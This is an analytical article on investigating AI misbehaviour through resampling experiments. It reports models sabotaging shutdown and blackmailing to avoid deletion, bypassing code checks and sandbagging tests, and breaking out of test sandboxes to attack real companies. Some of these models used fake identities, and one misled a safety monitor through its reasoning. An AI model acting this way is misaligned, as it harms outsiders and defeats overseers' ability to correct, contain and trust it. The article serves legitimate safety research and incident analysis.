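*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. In the accompanying paper, *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and collect possible explanations for its behavior. They then test each explanation by changing the prompt or the environment. Because nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, the paper looks for agreement between separate experiments. It applies this procedure in six environments where models behave in worrying ways.

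In one of them, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a certain type of programming error to a code library and then save its work. The library was already full of such errors, so the check blocked the save. The model could fix them all or disobey its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

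If the model was avoiding effort, it should take fewer shortcuts when there are fewer errors to fix, and shortcuts did decline steadily as the number of errors fell. If it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the model was disposed to avoid work.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* then tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that the user would object. The model could choose between a narrow later review that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would catch it. A model hiding its conduct should choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not. The paper treats this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up something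 it knew was wrong. The experiments therefore make an honest mistake about the task unlikely, but leave open whether the model was reckless or knowingly defied the user.

The post also claims more broadly that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations, and it lists ten cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones, apparently because it took the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics, but it copied answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which is roughly what the table predicts for carelessness.

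The ten cases are weaker support for the claim than they look, because they were chosen to make a point and in three of them Anthropic was explaining the behaviour of its own models. "Benign" is also a broad label. It includes Claude Mythos Preview using methods its users would not have endorsed because its drive to finish the task outweighed the risk, which is close to the definition of recklessness. In a further case, researchers removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and its rate of blackmailing people who threatened to delete it fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly contributed, but it does not explain the blackmail that continued without it.

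*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a larger study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a more even balance. The institute ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 environments while randomly switching 12 features on and off. Six of the features, such as a conflict with the operators or a threat to the agent's continued operation, were strategic, meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave. About half of the changes in unsanctioned behaviour came from the strategic features. Giving the model goals that conflicted with the operators' multiplied the rate of such behaviour by roughly 1.5.

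UK AISI acknowledges that other features would have produced a different split, and that it doesn't know why goal conflict has this effect. The conflict may simply draw the model's attention to the harmful option. The full paper, *Propensity Inference* (2026), names four of its own environments where it is debatable whether the behaviour was wrong. In one, the model learns that its parent company is apparently spying on a competitor, and the test is whether the model tells someone who claims to work for the US Department of Justice.

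Later forensic work also found signs of strategy. *Why do models task game?* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's readiness to exploit a task's scoring depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. A model that was merely confused would have little reason to respond to the grader's ability. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 objected that people attribute too much model behavior to confusion. In their experiments, o3 deliberately underperformed on tests, and neither obedience nor a wish to please a grader fully explained this.

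### Models that resisted shutdown

The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs when the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed that instruction every time.

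Many readers saw a survival instinct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected a simpler cause, since the models had orders both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| Instructions and situation | Runs in which the model complied at once |
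|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A further statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

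OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions. We can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6% after 500 runs with no failures, and below about 0.3% after 1,000.

The last row of the table helps distinguish a model that wanted to survive from one that only wanted to finish its work, because only the first should still resist shutdown once the work is done. Gemini's reasoning also supports the explanation that it wanted to finish. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared its position to that of a player in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game.

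Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Sabotage became more common when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wordings in their own environment and found them less effective than the wording they had written. Theirs had also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes thought that accepting a shutdown meant doing nothing.

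The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even looking around the file system, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, also used Palisade's measure. The replication leaves open whether resistance would return under Google DeepMind's clarified instructions if, for instance, the model were under more pressure to finish.

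When Palisade warned its models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in all of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw no change when they threatened Gemini with deletion, but they made the threat only after stating which instruction took priority. The results may differ because a threat affects a model only when the model is unsure what to do. Palisade's researchers also thought that the models had probably recognised their warning as fiction.

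The two teams agree more on the main point than the debate suggested. Palisade's original post offered survival as one hypothesis among several, and Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* later described the models as resisting shutdown to keep pursuing their goals. A commenter on the original post found further support for this view. He rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule under which the model earned its points by shutting down when told to. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini avoided it once. Adding a warning like Palisade's that the model would never run again made almost no difference.

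The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring this is. A critic of Google DeepMind's post argued that being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is following the reasoning that safety researchers have feared. In the critic's view, clear orders stop the model only because it currently gives them more weight than finishing the task. One of the researchers replied that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, the instructions can also set limits, and that lasting goals nobody gave it would be far more dangerous. The critic answered that a model that rediscovers the value of avoiding shutdown in every session poses much the same risk as one that always values it.

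The experiments do not settle that argument, but they give little evidence of a survival drive in this environment and good evidence that the models' eagerness to finish contributed to the behaviour. That eagerness is a disposition of the model, even if vague instructions brought it out. The instructions in the second row of the table were not especially vague either. They told Gemini to comply, and in 16% of runs it did something else first. Ambiguous instructions are therefore only part of the explanation, because a more cautious model would have resolved the same ambiguity by letting the machine shut down.

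### Testing each action before it happens

Forensic tests happen after the harm, but *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logic to block prompt injections while the agent is working. Before each tool call runs, it tests whether the user's request or outside content caused the call.

Write T for the user's task, A for the agent's past actions and O for everything its tools have returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | T, A, O). AttriGuard runs the model again on

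π(· | T, A, O′)

where O′ is a rewritten version of the tool results that keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as a command. If the model proposes the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats it as the product of an injection. With a weakened README, Dana's agent would still ask to install *ledgerparse*, because setting up the project requires it, but it would probably no longer upload her key.

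The second run has to start from the same past actions as the first. Otherwise, small differences between the runs would build up and hide whether the rewriting had caused the change. AttriGuard also prepares several rewrites of different strengths, since a thorough one may remove information the task needs and a gentle one may leave a disguised instruction intact. It compares the calls by meaning because a model rarely words the same call the same way twice.

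In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on four models across two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Agents using it completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks than unprotected ones and used about twice as much text. CaMeL, a defence that makes the agent plan its work before it sees any outside content, also stopped every fixed attack, but agents using it completed about 20% fewer harmless tasks and used about five times as much text. When an automated attacker could study AttriGuard and revise its attacks repeatedly, it succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

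AttriGuard does not cover cases where the user lets outside text determine what the agent does. If Dana asks her agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add tasks. AttriGuard does cover requests that delegate only part of a decision, such as asking the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page may then determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should still stop the page from causing an email to Carol.

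A call that passes the test gives us no evidence about whether the agent meant well. A model that intended to leak the key would propose the upload whether or not the README mentioned it, so the call would pass. A call based on a false statement in the operator's instructions would also pass, because AttriGuard rewrites only what the tools return. A blocked call shows that outside text led the agent to propose it, but that text may have deceived the agent about the address rather than given it an order.

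### Where the tests can mislead

Asking the model would be much simpler, but He and colleagues avoid this because a hijacked model can invent a justification for what it did. When Palisade tried it, one model reported that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, although its instructions had been the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden habits, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models do not admit to when asked directly. Self-reports can still be informative. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models that had become harmful through further training rated themselves as more harmful, and revised the rating after training had corrected them. An investigator can reasonably draw hypotheses from a model's account, provided that other evidence confirms them.

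An agent's list of reasons, even if sincere, may be a poor guide to which reason mattered most. *Why did my model do that?* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's pitch to investors. The files included a legal review revealing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs and gave many reasons. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

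The same experiment shows that changing one thing at a time can mislead. Warnings fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the stronger reasons were gone, so an investigator who tested only single changes would have wrongly dismissed the country as irrelevant. When one reason is removed, another can still produce the warning, just as a second poisoned package would have stolen Dana's key if the first had been clean.

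Edits can also change more than the investigator intended. Stating that the address belongs to a stranger corrects the agent's belief, but it also suggests that somebody is worried about the key. An edited record may also be unnatural because it attributes to the model words or actions that it would never have produced. In one experiment in *Why did my model do that?*, DeepSeek R1 kept deceiving people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had written for it. None of the other models they studied did this. A restart from an edited transcript may therefore measure how a model continues from behaviour that someone else wrote for it.

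Models may also notice that they are being tested, and it is hard to predict how this will bias the result. A model might behave well to pass, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research in which Gemini models recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose. In the investor experiment, fewer than 10% of runs mentioned a possible test, and those runs had almost the same results as the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing so.

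An agent may hold a false belief because the belief is useful to it, and telling it the truth once may not reveal that motive. Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes justified its shortcuts by reasoning that its approach was more proper than the user's. This reasoning seems to have been an excuse to avoid work rather than an honest difference of opinion, because the model never recommended leaving the errors when asked in the third person, and it took the shortcut more often when there was more work to avoid. Investigators could test Dana's agent in the same way, by varying how much effort it would save if it believed that the address was a licence server. An honest belief should depend on the evidence about the address, and should not become more common as the alternative becomes more tedious.

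### What METR would have investigators ask

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, wants AI companies to carry out this kind of inquiry after every serious incident. It called for this in summer 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead the investigations, or at least review them in depth. They would ask:

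- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it deceive people or collude with other copies?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly?
- Would the developer's planned remedy deal with the cause?

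The table of predictions doesn't cover the questions about training. Restarting Dana's agent can show that it uploads keys when a README includes instructions to do so, but not how it developed that habit. METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, developers would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

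METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also scores each incident separately for how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and for what it did to avoid detection. An agent that openly uploads Dana's key while knowing that it shouldn't would score high on overreach and low on deception. An investigator who looked only for a cover-up, as in the review test with Kimi K2 Thinking, would miss the overreach.

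These tests require records and access that outsiders seldom have. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers keep at least the full transcript and copies of the files as they were at the time, and suggests that a language model could imitate outside services that have since changed. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out the agent's chain of thought, where a forensic investigation begins.

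METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in without much of what it had asked for. Its *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) mostly covers a single week in July and leaves out OpenAI's planned remedies and earlier incidents during training. The investigators had no access to the main model involved, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had written during the attack, but could not rerun it with the evidence changed.

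## The 2026 break-ins during misconfigured security tests

After its models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, Anthropic reran them with the evidence changed, which METR's investigators could not do. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment, but the results led it to conclude in September that the models had also been misaligned.

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company noticed. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's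 public products, though they had received their normal safety training.

### The July verdict

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents that turned up in a review of 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four separate runs.
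- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package index. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, but acknowledged that the line between the two is not sharp. Because it had told the models they were offline, Anthropic thought they had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not by itself warn a model that the target is real. The Claude models had used an open connection,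 whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from a test earlier that month. None of the three Claude models seemed to pursue a goal of its own, and the newest had stopped without prompting.

Even in July, this verdict fitted Opus 4.7 badly. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real and carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. A false belief that the internet is simulated cannot explain an attack by a model that knew its target was real. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

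Anthropic followed the custom of blameless postmortems and planned its fixes as if the responsibility were its own. By the end of August it was also examining the models more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two failings of the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and adds that the test setup contributed.

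### The September verdict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It identifies two recurring forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify continuing. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted its strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had based them on the models' chain of thought.

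Anthropic used four methods and acknowledges weaknesses in each:

- Reading the chain of thought. Models do not write down everything that affects their actions.
- Interrupting the recorded run with a question, such as whether the target is real. The answers varied with the wording of the question.
- Examining the model's internal activity, partly with a tool that describes it in sentences. The tool sometimes makes things up.
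- Transcript resampling. The edited records and simulated results may be unrealistic, and a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing misbehaviour that is already in the record.

Anthropic most trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them, but both depend on the model reporting honestly about itself. Language models classified most of the outputs, so comparisons between two versions of a record are more reliable than any single percentage.

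### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It had read in the exercise's documents that a user at its target regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Hertz had found the same weakness in real companies' documentation, but in this run the agent was the attacker. Registering on PyPI required an email address, and the model spent most of the run trying to get one. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

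Early in the run, the agent wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026 and it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections, and it never seriously reconsidered this conclusion.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real by showing each result from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether it was real.

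This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while nobody asked the model during the run. The model in the run also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its operator had told it to. How long it should have kept expecting one depends on how often test designers fake the kind of thing it saw. Suppose it began 99% sure that the internet was simulated, and each independent piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven pieces, the real internet would be the slightly likelier explanation. If designers nearly always fake such details, it would take far more than seven. A company website is easy to fake, but Mythos 5 also encountered a working payment page, PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, and security scanners that installed its package, which together would be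 a lot to build for one exercise.

The model's answers to questions suggest that something besides the evidence shaped its belief. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time it uploaded the package, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. The harness condensed the model's history twice during the run. Acknowledgements fell after one condensation and jumped to about 40% after the other, so the wording of the record seems to have mattered too.

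Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often in what Anthropic described as a private note that operators would not read, in 27% of answers instead of 13%. Whenever it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

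Anthropic resampled the run by restarting it just before the model committed to the upload and adding signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates. With these signs, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without them. Rates of action were also high, whatever the evidence, when the run was restarted from a slightly earlier point, before the model had done any harm. These runs are the best evidence of recklessness, because the model recognised a risk to outsiders and did not change its behaviour.

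Mythos 5 would avoid a target it accepted as real, but strongly suspecting that a target was real did not stop it. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This counts against malice, because a model that wanted to hurt outsiders would have had no reason to stop.

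Reminders about the limits of the exercise quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its input, and in 40% when the model had taken three turns after the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going contributed to the biased reading of new evidence, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

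The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%), the tool that writes descriptions produced a description indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic considers such results inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading.

### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag, then discovered the real company. It noted that the site was real and that the 433 people in its database were "real app users". It then downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. When Anthropic interrupted the attack with questions, the model answered that the company was real in 89% of cases, and that the model had permission to access the system in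 75%. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

Anthropic replayed the attack with four versions of the record:

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get round a login | Total acting against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
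| Banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If so, the registration record changed the total by only one run. More proof that the company was real should make no difference to a model that already knew it was. The banner made a large difference, especially to the more damaging actions, so the attack depended on the model's belief that it had permission.

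The model had hardly examined that belief. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A careful agent could have asked itself the same thing before deleting anything.

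Anthropic calls this conduct reckless. Legally, recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Opus 4.7 seldom considered that it might lack permission, so that failure looks more like negligence. Mythos 5 fits the legal definition better, because it wrote that its target might be real and proceeded anyway.

### The internal research model

The research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, was partway through its task when the environment automatically shut down the target machine. The model reached the internet while searching for the target, and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) about whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, tried to break into several and got into one.

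Some of the evidence suggested a simulation. For example, a well-known storage site was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. Even so, a separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model had read only 31% of it that way during the run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of runs that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke. Unlike Mythos 5, this model had at least tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, and it always conceded some bias when Anthropic questioned it afterwards.

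In July, Anthropic had treated this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the real name contributed to its decision. Anthropic also tried inserting statements into the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after a statement that the target was real, 14% of the time after a neutral statement, and never after a statement that it was in a simulation.

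Writing the conclusion into the model's reasoning is a strong intervention because it skips the step where this model went wrong. The 100% figure shows that the model would stop once it accepted that the target was real, but not that ordinary evidence would lead it to accept this.

Anthropic also does not know what the 5.5% implies for a longer run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might have gone on indefinitely.

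Anthropic rewrote the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that the environment had failed. In runs restarted from the moment it found its target gone, the model quit within four turns every time. In runs restarted from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Without the option to quit, the model left the real systems alone when given unmistakable evidence that they were real, but it always went looking for other targets that might be simulated. It could eventually have mistaken another real system for a simulation.

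### The early version of Opus 4.6

The early version of Opus 4.6 was the model most trapped by its environment. It accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a stranger's machine, used a password stored there to gain full control, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

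This model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that the machines belonged to the exercise. Only about 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop. The research model's behaviour makes it likely that a working abort command would have prevented the break-in, but nobody has shown this because Anthropic found the case late and did not resample it.

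### How much remains with the environment

Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the "proximate cause" of the incidents and believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment. All four were therefore environment-induced failures. But each break-in also required the model to attack, so there is no natural way to divide the harm between the environment and the model.

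It is more informative to separate the faults that gave the models access from those that misled or trapped them. The open connection only gave them access. The false statement that they were offline and the lack of stated limits could mislead all four, and each exercise also had its own problems.

| Model | Further problems in its surroundings | What the model did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | An abort command that did not work | Rarely considered that the machines might belong to strangers |
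| Research model | A target that shut down, with no permitted way to stop | Read mixed evidence in favour of carrying on |
| Opus 4.7 | A fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company | Did not check whether it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Documents that pointed to an unregistered package | Explained away strong evidence, and carried on when it suspected the truth |

In each successive row, the environment is less of an excuse for the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 could not leave a task that it knew was impossible. Mythos 5 got its false belief from its operator, but kept it even though most of what it saw afterwards contradicted it.

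Replays that keep the record the same and change only the model support the view that Mythos 5's disposition mattered. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it held back in about 23% of single-turn replays. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time, and most of the other models did so more than half the time, so the situation did not force the outcome. Replays of the research model's transcript support this view less clearly, because Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the neighbouring machines. Anthropic warns that a single turn added to another model's record is a poor guide to what a model would do from the beginning.

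Mythos 5's reasoning also weakened one of the environment's defences, a monitor that checks past runs for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's public hacking filters would have ended the Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and research-model runs early, although they also block legitimate security exercises. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

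Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify that their sandboxes are sealed, confirm that every challenge has a solution, and state what is in scope. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a claim becomes false, and a model that discovers this may start to doubt other things it was told.

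### How training may have shaped the models

Developers also build environments for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a task's intended solution does not work, the model may earn its reward by cheating. Because many training environments are simulations, a model may also learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

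Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of episodes in Mythos 5's training, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that nothing was real. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, where the model invented data, guessed passwords or bypassed logins. These settings were simulated, as the model believed, but it later used the same excuse on PyPI, which was real.

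The habit's frequency in the affected groups of tasks fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it, so the record does not show that training steadily rewarded the habit. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, yet it shows less biased reasoning than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

There is better evidence about the effect of leaving out training environments in which the task was impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic had prepared a few of these environments and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version without them, partly because staff found that version more usable and partly because the company suspected that the environments made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from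 a partway checkpoint of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such environments. The resulting model had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model and 6 for the checkpoint from which both had started. A model graded the responses, and the scenarios were simulated, but the experiment did change the training itself.

Anthropic also tested whether faulty training environments can produce more serious misbehaviour. It trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic did not see the same degree of misbehaviour in the model before this training. The experiment deliberately concentrated the faults, so it does not show how they affected Mythos 5. But such faults were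 not rare in ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and human reviewers had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms.

A faulty training environment can thus contribute to a break-in long before the test begins. Under Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, a flaw left in the model by training counts as an intrinsic reason for the harm, so the faulty environment does not clear the model of misalignment the way a broken abort command might. The model keeps that flaw in every later environment, including correctly configured ones.

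### OpenAI's break-out and the British test

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them by finding and exploiting a flaw in the environment. The effort this took is evidence about the models in a way that using an open connection is not. According to METR's reconstruction, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Each Claude incident, by contrast, involved a single agent.

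The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet and switched off some safety filters. The institute's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The code was never accepted, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic had stressed in its September report that Claude did not try to hide its actions in the four earlier incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty".

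The environment contributed to this incident, though not through an accidental connection. UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says some of the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten runs with that error, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. Stating limits in instructions may therefore be necessary, but it was not sufficient with this model.

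In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for the institute by replicating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people involved were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If those answers were sincere, Mythos 5 cannot be excused for those attacks on the grounds that it believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

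### What outsiders have made of it

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four Claude incidents, giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, it did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. However, that review was based on the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

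The resampling figures therefore still depend on Anthropic's own analysis, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. The September verdict is less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, which makes it more credible. Its finding that newer models behave better deserves more caution, because Anthropic sells those models.

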